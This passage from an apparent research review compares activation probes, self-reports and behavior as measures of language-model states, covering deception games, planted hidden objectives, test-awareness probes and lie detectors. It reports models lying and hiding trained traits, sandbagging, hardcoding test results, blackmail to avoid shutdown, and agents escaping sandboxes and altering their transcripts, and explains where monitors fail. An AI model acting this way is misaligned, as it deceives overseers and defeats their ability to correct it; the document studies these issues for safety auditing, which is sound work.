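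Contreras measured the same tendencies with two self-report formats: direct statements, and short scenarios in which the model had to choose an action. The models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07.

Self-reports can agree much better when the format stays similar. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) wrote three versions of a questionnaire with no sentences in common and gave them to 41 models. The questionnaire measures two traits: a model's willingness to claim distress, loss of control and personal flaws, and its tendency to describe itself as warm, absorbed and in touch with meaning. Scores for the same trait correlated at 0.84 across versions, compared with 0.27 for different traits.

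This passes Campbell and Fiske's test comfortably and rules out the possibility that the scores depend on particular sentences. But all three versions are questionnaires that a model fills in about itself, so the 0.84 is closer to a measure of reliability than of validity. When Plisiecki and colleagues asked models about their own functional equivalent of each state, instead of asking them to answer as themselves, the scores correlated with the originals at only 0.60 and 0.43.

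Plisiecki and colleagues also compared 67 models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Scores for the warm self-description rose in 62 of the models, and the researchers conclude that post-training installs it. The questionnaire alone can't show whether anything else about the models changed.

In *ActTraitBench*, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) tried to establish what their behavioral tests measured by first validating them on people. Among 94 participants, decisions in short scenarios correlated at 0.38 to 0.56 with questionnaire scores for the same broad personality trait, and most correlations between different traits were low. They then gave the tests to 14 language models and calculated the average squared difference between each model's questionnaire scores and its decision scores. For people, this average was 0.445.

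For one very small model, with 1.7 billion parameters, both sets of scores were bunched around the middle of the scale, so they could hardly differ. This makes its result of 0.189 look better than human consistency. The tests work with people, but, as Yang and colleagues recognize, the same scenarios may not measure the same traits in a model.

### When self-reports predict behavior

Questions about a specific task can predict a model's behavior better than general personality questions. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, compared a standard personality questionnaire with questions about the model's attitudes and intentions toward a specific task. The approach comes from the theory of planned behavior, which predicts people's behavior better than broad personality traits do. The four tasks tested risk-taking in a card game, giving in to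 social pressure, honesty about confidence, and implicit bias. They ran 11 models under about 54 combinations of settings each and calculated the correlations within each model.

When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behavior on the first three tasks. The average was 0.67 for honesty, 0.47 for social pressure and 0.22 for risk-taking. The best results from the personality questionnaire were no higher than 0.07. Averages for individual models ranged from −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

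For implicit bias, the correlation was −0.59, so models that stated a stronger intention to avoid bias tended to give more biased answers. Kocielnik and colleagues count this result as support for the theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. The same result would be a failure in a test of convergent validity, and a theory compatible with either a positive or a negative correlation is harder to refute.

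The agreement weakened for most models when the questions and the task were in separate conversations. It persisted for implicit bias and honesty but fell sharply for social pressure. Kocielnik and colleagues found that a model asked to evaluate a policy tends to adopt it without being told to. Some of the agreement within a conversation therefore arises because the questionnaire influences the behavior it is supposed to predict. Martorell and Bianchi's mood ratings have a similar weakness, since they agree with the probe mainly once the question is part of the text.

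Persona prompts, which assign the model a character, made its self-reports more consistent across conversations but did not make its behavior match them. More consistent self-reports are easier to measure, but they may only describe the assigned character.

None of these figures is an exact benchmark for the mood study. Contreras compared models with one another, as did Plisiecki and colleagues. Kocielnik and colleagues compared different settings of one model, and Martorell and Bianchi compared moments in a model's conversations. But the figures do make it hard to justify using a model's self-report as the standard for judging a probe.

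### Activation scores that predict behavior

A probe can also be compared directly with a model's behavior. *Persona Vectors* (Runjin Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations used to monitor and control character traits. The score along a trait's vector at the last token of a prompt, before the model has written anything, can predict how strongly the reply will express that trait when the prompt encourages it.

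Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, used hidden states at the same position in the prompt to predict when a suppressed behavior would return. Training a model on narrowly harmful material, such as bad medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Inoculation prompting reduces this by adding an instruction to every training example. In this study, the instruction told the model that it was a malicious assistant. The model then tends to link the bad behavior to the instruction and behaves better when the instruction is absent.

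The behavior is still there to be triggered. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 1.2% of replies were misaligned when there was no system prompt, and 48.1% when the malicious-assistant instruction returned. Less obvious prompts also brought some of it back. Kwon and colleagues wanted to know which prompts would do so. For each one, they calculated

a(t) = average over questions q of cos(h(q, t), μ)

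where h(q, t) is the activation vector at the end of the prompt for question q with system prompt t, and μ is the average vector for the inoculated training examples. They compared this score with the share of replies that showed the behavior, using one set of questions for the activations and another for the replies. A second experiment did the same for a harmless habit, writing in capital letters.

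| Behavior and model | Activation similarity | Similarity of the prompts' text |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned replies, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misaligned replies, 14 billion parameters | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, 7 billion parameters | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, 14 billion parameters | 0.92 | −0.19 |

These rank correlations are far higher than any in the mood study. Nobody trained the activation score on the behavior it predicts, and the question sets are separate, so shared questions can't explain the agreement. The comparison with text similarity also addresses the possibility that the score only detects prompts worded like the original instruction.

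The task was easier than ranking ordinary conversations because the prompts ranged from harmless to openly malicious, which gave the scores a wide range to track. Kwon and colleagues also made it easier by selecting the layer with the highest correlation in a sweep over all layers, though they describe the trigger prompts used for that sweep as held out. The results are correlational and do not include a test of whether either behavior's score also predicts the other behavior. If similarity to the malicious-assistant examples predicted capital letters just as well, the score would be detecting something more general than misalignment.

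### Emotion probes and self-rated sentiment in Claude

Comparisons on the largest models come mainly from developers, who can read activations that outside researchers cannot. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, compares emotion probes with the model's ratings of its own situation. Another Claude model interviewed it on 41 questions, about 40 times each, such as how much it values being able to end a conversation. On questions about potentially negative aspects of its situation, the model's ratings of its own sentiment averaged 4.51, slightly above neutral, on a scale from 1 (highly negative) to 7 (highly positive).

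Anthropic then compared the model's ratings with the scores of 57 emotion probes, taken from the turn in which the model gave its rating. The strongest rank correlations were between 0.3 and 0.4 in absolute value, including 0.40 for "refreshed" and −0.37 for "exasperated". As expected, pleasant emotions went with higher ratings and unpleasant ones with lower ratings.

These are the strongest results among 57 probes, so a typical probe agreed less well. They also come from the turn containing the rating, where Martorell and Bianchi found agreement in smaller models. Their wellbeing figure of 0.33 after the question is similar in size, though the statistics differ. The correlations cannot show that the model was reporting a state it was already in without a reading from before the rating was requested.

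The subject of the interview could also produce some of the agreement. A question about being shut down might lower the rating and activate probes for unpleasant emotions just because of its wording. Anthropic warns that the probes respond to surface meaning and context. Calculating the correlations separately for each of the 41 questions would remove much of this effect.

Both measures changed with how the interview was conducted. Telling the model that the questions came from Anthropic's welfare team made the probe scores more positive. Average ratings differed by 0.85 points between interviewers who led the model in a positive direction and those who led it in a negative direction, over six times the difference between Mythos 5 and its predecessor Opus 4.8. Anthropic examined the interviews in which ratings and probe scores differed most and found no clear sign that the model was suppressing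 internal states. It said that to be confident of this, it would need to better understand how the two measures are related.

Anthropic has reported that steering a model toward desperation made it more likely to blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. This is further evidence that the emotion directions affect behavior, which makes the probes relevant even if the sentiment ratings turn out to predict probe readings poorly.

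Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model's self-rated sentiment as highly consistent across repeated interviews. The most common concern in the model's responses was that its self-reports might not be valid, because training may have taught it to answer positively. Training may also have shaped this concern, since it is itself a self-report.

### Four measures of awareness of being tested

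Because a model that recognizes a test may act differently in it, Anthropic measured this awareness in Mythos 5 in four ways:

| Measure | How Anthropic calculated it |
|---|---|
| Probes | Combined score on three directions, for being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed |
| Translated activations | Share of 300 sampled tokens whose activations, turned into short descriptions by another network, mentioned a test |
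| Follow-up rating | The model's own estimate, from 0 to 1, that the finished conversation was a test |
| Spontaneous mention | Whether the model brought up the possibility unprompted in its reasoning or replies |

The first two use activations, and the other two are behavioral. All four scores were higher for scenarios that another Claude model had judged more suspicious. The probes, translated activations and follow-up ratings also distinguished test conversations from real ones overall. A researcher who had tried only one of them might have considered it validated.

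Yet Anthropic describes the correlations among those three measures across test conversations as positive but small. Each measure was also only weakly related to spontaneous mentions. The two activation-derived measures differed most on tests built from real coding sessions. Probe scores for these tests were about the same as for genuine use, while scores from the translated activations and the follow-up ratings were markedly higher. Many scenarios looked different from genuine use only in the translations, and few did only in the probes.

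On the most realistic tests, one activation-derived measure agreed with the model's own estimate and the other did not, so the disagreement is not simply between the model's internals and its behavior. Anthropic suggests that awareness of being tested may have several parts, or that some of the measures may be noisy or flawed. The first explanation could easily apply to the probe score, which averages three directions that represent different things. For example, a model can expect somebody to monitor its work without thinking that the work is a test.

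The other measures also have known faults. The network that translates activations can invent details. Asking for a follow-up rating may create the awareness it is meant to detect, because the model may conclude that the conversation was a test only when it reasons carefully about the question. Spontaneous mentions probably miss cases where the model suspects a test but doesn't say so.

Agreement was somewhat better for a related trait, awareness of being graded, which Anthropic studied in a slightly different version of the model. In coding tasks with a high risk of the model tailoring its work to the grader, probe scores were higher on attempts whose translated activations mentioned a grader. Both the translations and a monitor that read only the model's written reasoning showed more signs of this awareness as training went on. This shared trend is weak evidence by itself, since any two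 quantities that increase during training will be correlated. The text monitor also flagged far fewer cases than the translations did.

Anthropic suppressed each of the three awareness directions in 200 scenarios. Suppressing the direction for behaving differently when observed made the model mention tests less often and misbehave more. Suppressing the direction for being monitored increased misbehavior but did not clearly reduce mentions of tests. Suppressing the direction built specifically to represent being tested had no more effect than suppressing unrelated directions, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving. Suppressing some of those unrelated directions also changed misbehavior by amounts comparable to the largest effect, so the drop in mentions of tests is more convincing than the rise in misbehavior.

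## Experiments in which the true state is known

When Anthropic's four measures of test awareness disagreed, nobody could tell which was wrong, because nobody knew how aware of the test the model was. More correlations can narrow the possibilities but rarely show which measure is wrong. Some researchers have therefore created the state themselves. They give a model a fact and reward it for misreporting it, or they train a behavior into a model and see which methods find it. They can then check internal measures and behavioral tests separately against the state they created. But a state created for an experiment may not resemble one that arises in ordinary training.

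### A game with allies and rivals

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu used such an experiment to examine truth probes that score below chance when a model is deceptive. Earlier studies had reported AUROCs of about 0.37 in these cases. The choice of training examples for the probe can produce below-chance scores, so such a score is not by itself evidence that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

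In the game, the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and tell a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters whose meanings change from trial to trial, so a probe can't learn a fixed letter for either answer.

| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
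| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

On ally trials, the secret bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those trials gets the same labels whether it is meant to detect the truth or the answer the model is supposed to give. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. It could easily happen by accident, because honest answers are an obvious source of examples for a truth probe.

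### Why the two AUROCs sum to one

The same labels and the same activations produce the same probe, so the "truth probe" and the "prescribed-answer probe" give every rival trial the same score. On rival trials, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the secret bit. Take any two rival trials with different bits. If the trial with bit 1 has the higher score, the pair counts as correct for truth and incorrect for the prescribed answer. If it has the lower score, the reverse is true, and a tie counts as half for each. AUROC is the share of correct pairs, so

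AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1 − AUROC(truth)

Here are four rival trials with invented scores:

| Trial | Secret bit | Prescribed answer | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

Four pairs have different bits: A and C, A and D, B and C, and B and D. The trial with bit 1 scores higher only in the pair B and C, so the AUROC for truth is 0.25. In the other three pairs, the trial with a prescribed answer of 1 scores higher, so the AUROC for the prescribed answer is 0.75.

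We would therefore expect a good prescribed-answer probe to have a truth AUROC near zero. Such a score does not show that the activations no longer encode whether a statement is true.

### Fitting on both kinds of trial

Jayabahu's remedy is mixed fitting, training the probe on ally and rival trials together, with the secret bit as the label. The two possible labels then differ on half the examples. The table compares both kinds of probe at the final layer on the same held-out rival trials.

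| Model | How it learned the game | Rivals told something false | Ally-fitted probe | Mixed-fit probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Rewards | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rewards | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Instructions | 80% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, other training settings | Rewards | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B | Rewards | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The first row averages three training runs. In all five cases, the true bit was still there for a linear probe to find.

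The last two models had learned to give every rival the same answer, which is false about half the time. Their probes fitted on ally trials ranked rival trials mostly by the truth, although the training labels were as ambiguous as before. The two Llama models started from the same network and differed only in training settings, yet their ally-fitted probes scored 0.056 and 0.815. When two labels match on every training example, the training data don't determine which label a probe will follow on new cases.

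Reversing the Gemma probe's scores would not make it a usable truth probe. The reversed scores would rank rival trials correctly, but if the original scores ranked ally trials correctly, the reversed scores would rank those backwards.

The mixed-fit probes had about 700 training examples and the ally-fitted probes about 350, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers. However, too few examples would normally push a probe's score toward 0.5, not toward 0.006. The more serious practical problem is that mixed fitting requires labeled examples of the model deceiving someone, which a safety team may not have if it has not yet caught the model doing so.

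### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers often train a new probe for each prompt, checkpoint or model, so a difference in scores may come from the model or just from the probe. To separate the two, Jayabahu tested Llama-3.1-8B with 15 differently worded instructions about how to treat rivals, without changing its weights. Jayabahu trained a probe on one wording and froze it, then compared it, for each of the other 14 wordings, with a probe refitted on that wording's ally trials.

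The refitted probes had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, which would suggest that some wordings made the model suppress the truth. The frozen probe's AUROCs stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. The largest difference was on a wording where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same rival trials. Both had classified every held-out ally trial for that wording correctly, so validating them only on honest answers would have given a researcher no reason to prefer either.

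Differences in behavior don't explain the range either. Two of the wordings led the model to deceive rivals at almost the same rate (80.3% and 80.5%), but their refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

A frozen probe can be less reliable than a refitted one. Jayabahu also applied mixed-fit probes from the original game, unchanged, to a version in which the model had to work out the bit. For the reward-trained Gemma model, the frozen probes' AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000.

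### Whether the model computes or uses the bit

The main weakness of the experiment is that the prompt in the original game states the bit, so a probe that recovers the bit may only be detecting a leftover copy of the prompt. The harder version addresses this by requiring the model to work out the bit. For example, the prompt might say that one queue holds 74 items and another holds 21, then give a rule for turning that comparison into a bit.

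For a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, the mixed-fit probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas it could read a stated bit by layer 4. The delay is good evidence that the probe was reading something the network had computed. But none of the models deceived rivals reliably in this version. In a repeat run, the instructed Gemma model gave false answers to 54.5% of rivals and answered only 73% of allies correctly. The contrast between 0.006 and 1.000 therefore applies only to a fact the model has been given.

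A perfect AUROC also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe reads. Jayabahu steered the reward-trained Gemma model along the mixed-fit direction at several strengths, and at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals became truthful. In an instructed model, on rival trials where the bit was 1, the share of truthful answers ranged from 37% to 52% across strengths of steering along the mixed-fit direction, and from 16% to 93% along the ally-fitted direction. The mixed-fit direction was therefore better for reading the truth but had less influence on the answer. Even the larger effect is ambiguous, because steering every trial the same way may just make the model favor the answer "1".

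### Models playing historical characters

Role-play offers a different kind of known case because the researcher knows why the model says false things. In 1882, Darwin would have accepted that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves, and a model playing him can assert this too. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether a truth probe still scores such claims as false.

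They studied 15 personas, ten of them historical people and five typical figures of an era, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B. For each persona they collected 120 false statements that the person would have believed and 120 false statements on matching topics that the person would have rejected. They induced the personas in four ways:

- a system prompt describing the character
- up to 32 biographical questions and answers placed in the prompt
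- fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character
- Open Character Training, a longer procedure that trains the model on a written account of the character's worldview and on the character's descriptions of itself

For comparison, they used models that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

They rescaled the probe's scores so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. For behavior, they had the model assert a false claim, told it that many experts disagreed, and recorded whether it defended the claim. They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. These are the results for the three kinds of training:

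| Training | Rise in probe score | Claims defended | Answers consistent with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Models fine-tuned on answers in character role-played convincingly, giving the character's identity in 98% of answers to questions about who they were. But the probe scores for the character's false beliefs barely rose, and the models usually withdrew those claims when challenged, often while staying in character. Prompting also changed what the model said much more than it changed the probe's scores. Under all four methods, though, falsehoods the character would have believed scored higher than matching falsehoods the character would have rejected.

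Open Character Training and emergent misalignment led models to defend false claims about equally often, but probe scores rose more than twice as much for emergent misalignment. This comparison is inexact because the +0.28 rise comes from statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people behind them, where the rise was greatest, while the 56% covers all 13 categories of statement. The character-trained models were also tested on different falsehoods. A character model trained with the same recipe and number of examples as the misaligned model was a better control, and its probe scores still rose less.

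The choice between refitted and frozen probes also matters here. Sturgeon and colleagues refitted the probe for each trained model. For emergent misalignment, a frozen probe from the original model gave an equal or larger rise, so refitting did not create that result. For Open Character Training, the frozen probe confirmed that scores rose for the character's false beliefs, but did not confirm that they fell for modern truths the character's era rejected. The trained model's behavior did support the fall, since it denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model.

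Sturgeon and colleagues worry that their probe may track how coherent or likely a statement sounds, because they trained it on straightforward facts, whereas a historical person's mistaken beliefs are false but sound plausible. Their results give this concern some support. Those false beliefs scored 0.43 after fine-tuning, a rise of only 0.05, so they must have scored about 0.38 before the model had learned any character, well above the average of 0 for false statements.

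Plausibility probably isn't the whole explanation. Within personas, the correlation between a statement's probe score and whether the model defended it averaged 0.21. The model defended about 7% of statements scoring one standard deviation below average and 27% of those scoring one standard deviation above. The relationship also held when Sturgeon and colleagues instead used the change in score from training, which removes the statement's initial plausibility. They also report that the direction separating beliefs the character held from those it rejected is almost perpendicular to the truth direction. This is weaker evidence, since probes with perpendicular weights can still have correlated scores.

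### Behaviors planted by training

Researchers can also plant a behavior in a model, called a model organism, and compare methods of finding the behavior. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* reports a game in which three of four teams discovered a planted objective without being told what it was. They used sparse autoencoders, behavioral attacks and analysis of the training data together, so the result is weak evidence about any one method.

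In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so they could repeat the search many times. They planted 14 behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, in 56 models and trained the models not to confess them. The investigator could chat with each model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess described the planted behavior.

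Three of the best tools exploit how a chat model produces text. Prefilling makes the model continue an answer someone else started, user sampling makes it write the user's next message, and text completion drops the chat format. On their own, these tools helped no more than ordinary chat, but they worked much better when another model generated varied prompts for them.

| Investigator's tools | Runs that found the behavior |
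|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

Steering toward honesty did harm because the steered models often admitted to misbehavior they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

The benefit of internal tools depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the model. With the weaker training against confession, internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the model had been trained on documents describing the behavior, but hardly changed it (33.5% to 34.4%) when the model had been trained on example conversations. With the stronger training against confession, internal tools did 3 to 4 percentage points worse than chat alone.

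These rates depend on the investigator's skill as well as the tool's validity. For a model that cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results, the investigator saw sparse autoencoder features about competitive programming but still asked only general questions about puzzles and code. In other cases an internal tool made a clear difference. For a model skeptical of AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle, a second model trained to answer questions about activations. The investigator succeeded in 15 with prefilling and generated prompts.

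An introspection adapter is a small set of additional weights that makes a model describe its own learned behaviors. It is harder to classify as an activation-derived measure or a behavioral test, because its output is a self-report but obtaining it requires changing the network. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained one across hundreds of models with known planted behaviors, then attached it to the AuditBench models. The investigator succeeded in 59% of runs with the adapter, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in their comparison and 44% for the best internal one. Since Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for text completion, the adapter's real lead may be small. The adapter also has a high false-positive rate and tends to report behaviors from its own training set.

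### Secrets and false explanations

Prompting did even better at recovering knowledge. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to act on a secret while denying knowledge of it. One model gave hints about a secret word, one followed a coded instruction, and one tailored its advice to the user's gender. When asked directly, the last two revealed their secrets more than 90% of the time under prefilling and user sampling. Internal tools also beat a baseline that used only the model's replies, but by a smaller margin. Almost no method recovered the secret word through direct questions.

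Cywiński and colleagues explain the weaker results from internal tools by noting that a model can refuse a question without using its secret, so its activations during the refusal may contain no trace of the secret. On ordinary requests, where the model had to use the secret, internal tools usually improved the guesses substantially. An activation-derived measure can therefore miss a trait because the prompt did not elicit it.

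Prompting has an advantage if the model will describe itself accurately. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled whether models did so. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule. Some learned to explain the rule correctly, some learned to give a false explanation, and some learned no explanation. Another model saw ten decisions and tried to predict the rest, with or without one tool.

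| Information beyond the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanation, obtained by prefilling | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

The model's explanation was the most useful information when it was true and worse than nothing when it was false. Gradients and relevance patching, a refinement of them, helped in every condition. Both estimate how strongly each part of the input affects the decision, so they measure influence rather than simply reading a property from the activations. The logit lens, which turns a middle layer's activations into predicted words, did not reliably help, and neither did the sparse autoencoder.

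Zhong and colleagues also examined what explained the variation in the tools' scores. In the car task, the logit lens scored each detail of a car, such as its color. The identity of the detail explained 47% of the variance in those scores, and whether the hidden rule used that detail explained only another 2%. For relevance patching, the figures were 3% and 56%. The logit lens scores therefore reflected what the model was reading about but were a poor measure of what it based its decision on. A researcher could hardly have detected this failure of discriminant validity without knowing the rule.

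### How realistic planted traits are

All these recovery rates come from models with deliberately planted traits, and the planting method can change the rates greatly. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant the same three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. An activation oracle still recovered the quirk much more easily from some models than from others.

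They then trained new models to have the quirks, using the outputs of the first set. The oracle identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in directly trained models but only 16.3% of the time in models trained on another model's text. Adding the quirk to the data of an ordinary training stage, which is closer to how a trait might develop in practice, also tended to make it harder to find. Because the quirk's strength was matched across versions, a behavioral test of that strength would have shown little difference between them.

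The training data can make internal tools look more effective than they are. For an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of their three kinds of model without unrelated conversations, and internal tools recovered the secret word unrealistically well. They then added ten unrelated examples for every relevant one. Adding unrelated data may not always solve the problem. When Szablewski and colleagues mixed in an equal amount, the oracle's accuracy fell in two of eight comparisons, rose in two and barely changed in four.

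Questioning can benefit from artifacts too. According to *Believe It or Not* (2025), asking a model whether it has any surprising beliefs often exposes a planted fact, because of quirks in the documents used to train it.

Planting can also damage a model in ways that make internal tools look worse. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that a sample of the Pando models scored about 14% lower than the original model on chat quality. They retrained these models on the same rules with a gentler method. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most, so the damage may explain some of its poor results in *Pando*.

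Knowing the answer in advance can also inflate the results. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), some models deliberately underperformed. Probes and sparse autoencoders showed promise only after the investigators had learned which models these were. The researchers warn that this is weak evidence that the tools would have worked in the original search, without that knowledge.

Tools that translate activations into text also need independent tests. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes an auditing game in which an investigator had to find the single motivation behind dozens of odd behaviors planted in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, reports that the investigator succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the tool, four to five times the baseline rates. The tool is trained to turn activations into text from which a second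 network can rebuild them. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that this training improved results on all their tests at first, but that prolonging it could make the tool worse at some auditing tasks.

There is less evidence about traits that nobody planted. Shenoy and colleagues approximated this case by training adapters on two models that each already had a planted behavior, so the behavior was part of the starting point. With these adapters, the models reported their behaviors in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the same behaviors were planted after the adapter was trained. Introspection adapters may be better at describing recent changes than long-standing traits.

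Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested both planted and naturally occurring behaviors by a third route, retraining. They show a model blatant examples of a suspected behavior but let training change only a small fraction of the available weights. If the behavior is already present, the model should pick it up more easily. They measure this as

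R = behavior score after limited training / behavior score after full training

The method separated five models with planted behaviors from matched controls. Ten prefilling and persona prompts had failed to separate them, because both groups showed the behavior at similar rates.

As a naturally occurring example, Kane and colleagues used Qwen3.6-35B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. An earlier search over many prompts had found this behavior but had found no cases of the model lashing out at users or recommending hard drugs. When training could change 5% of the weights, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for both other behaviors.

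The false claims might be easier to teach any model, and the Qwen experiment had no comparison model to rule this out. A test on Gemma 3 included two. Gemma sometimes writes as if it were distressed after several turns of conversation, and it relearned this habit from 15–25% of the weights, while the two models without the habit did not. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with other tools in a realistic audit. The method also requires guessing which behavior to look for, whereas the AuditBench investigator had to work that out for itself.

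## Which measure to believe when they disagree

When a probe and a model's behavior disagree, most people have no planted state to check the two against, so they have to decide which to trust from what they know about the methods. General arguments support each measure, but none settles every case.

### The case for internals

Villuri and colleagues point out that human feedback rewards answers that are fluent, confident and agreeable. It does not directly supervise the network's internal states, so a model could learn to sound sure while its internal evidence stays as weak as before.

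A model may also tamper with the record of its behavior. In July 2026, AI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outside investigators had to work mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents wrote. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) notes that the agents had researched how to edit those transcripts, and that the investigators found small alterations in roughly 7% of the ones they evaluated.

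But training also affects the activations, because it changes the weights that produce both the activations and the model's output. The argument for trusting activation-derived measures therefore holds only if training a model to give false answers leaves the signal a probe reads largely intact.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) test that claim in *Did you lie?*. They trained 13 models to have a hidden trait and to deny it when asked. One, for example, assumes the user is a woman but says it doesn't know the user's gender. They fitted lie detectors to each of these models and to models that lied only because a prompt told them to. The table gives median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest replies classified as honest, so guessing at random would score about 0.5.

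| Detector | Lies told on instruction | Lies learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on instructions to be honest or deceptive | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Token probabilities on 50 unrelated yes–no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Hiding a trait was also a different kind of lie from the prompted ones, which could explain some of the drop. To check, Cooney and colleagues prompted ordinary models to hide the user's gender. The first probe did badly on these models too, so the type of lie explains at least part of its drop. The "Did you lie?" probe still scored 0.85, which suggests that training caused its decline. Nobody had trained the models against either probe.

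A language model that read the liars' written reasoning scored 0.82, higher than both probes. Part of that lead exists because Cooney and colleagues had discarded replies whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that activations are more reliable evidence.

### The case for behavior

A model affects people through its behavior. A patient who follows a model's bad medical advice suffers the same harm whether or not the model's activations contained better advice.

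There is also a philosophical argument for believing the behavioral test. On many accounts, believing something partly consists in being disposed to act on it. We doubt that someone really believes the ice is safe if they refuse to step on it. Decision theorists go further and infer a person's beliefs from their choices. If I offer you either a bet that pays a dollar if it rains tomorrow or one that pays a dollar if it snows, and you choose the rain bet, I can infer from your choice alone that you think rain is more likely.

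Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, accept that such accounts work for people but doubt that they work for language models. A model can't collect the dollar, and it isn't clear that it would want it. They also argued that models provided little behavior to interpret, because models made no long-term plans and acted only by producing text. Researchers can, however, read and edit everything inside the network, so Herrmann and Levinstein recommend looking there.

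Part of this reply is out of date. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes systems that browse the internet, run code and work on open-ended tasks by themselves, which gives researchers many more choices to observe. Even when a model only produces text, other tasks can reveal more than its answer to a direct question. Cooney and colleagues asked the model that assumes the user is a woman to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French. It used the feminine forms "allée" and "contente", although it denied knowing the user's gender when asked. On new tasks of this kind, models trained to assume one gender showed that assumption 60% of the time when built on one base model and 78% when built on another.

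A model's other behavior may agree with a probe even when its answer does not, so a conflict between the probe and the answer is not always a conflict between internals and behavior. The dispositional view, which holds that beliefs are nothing more than dispositions, supports testing behavior widely and gives no special weight to what the model says. It also supports using a probe if the probe's score predicts how the model will act in untested situations, as Kwon and colleagues' score did for prompts that revive bad behavior.

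### Letting the decision settle it

A third view is that the right measure depends on the decision being made. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. The weak hope is that a detector can be useful as one of several tools in an audit, even if it detects something merely correlated with lying, such as general misbehavior. The strong hope is that a detector could support claims like "this model does not believe it has goal G, with at least 95% probability", which a developer might rely on when arguing that a model is safe. They conclude that current detectors fall far short of the strong hope, but that the weak hope remains plausible.

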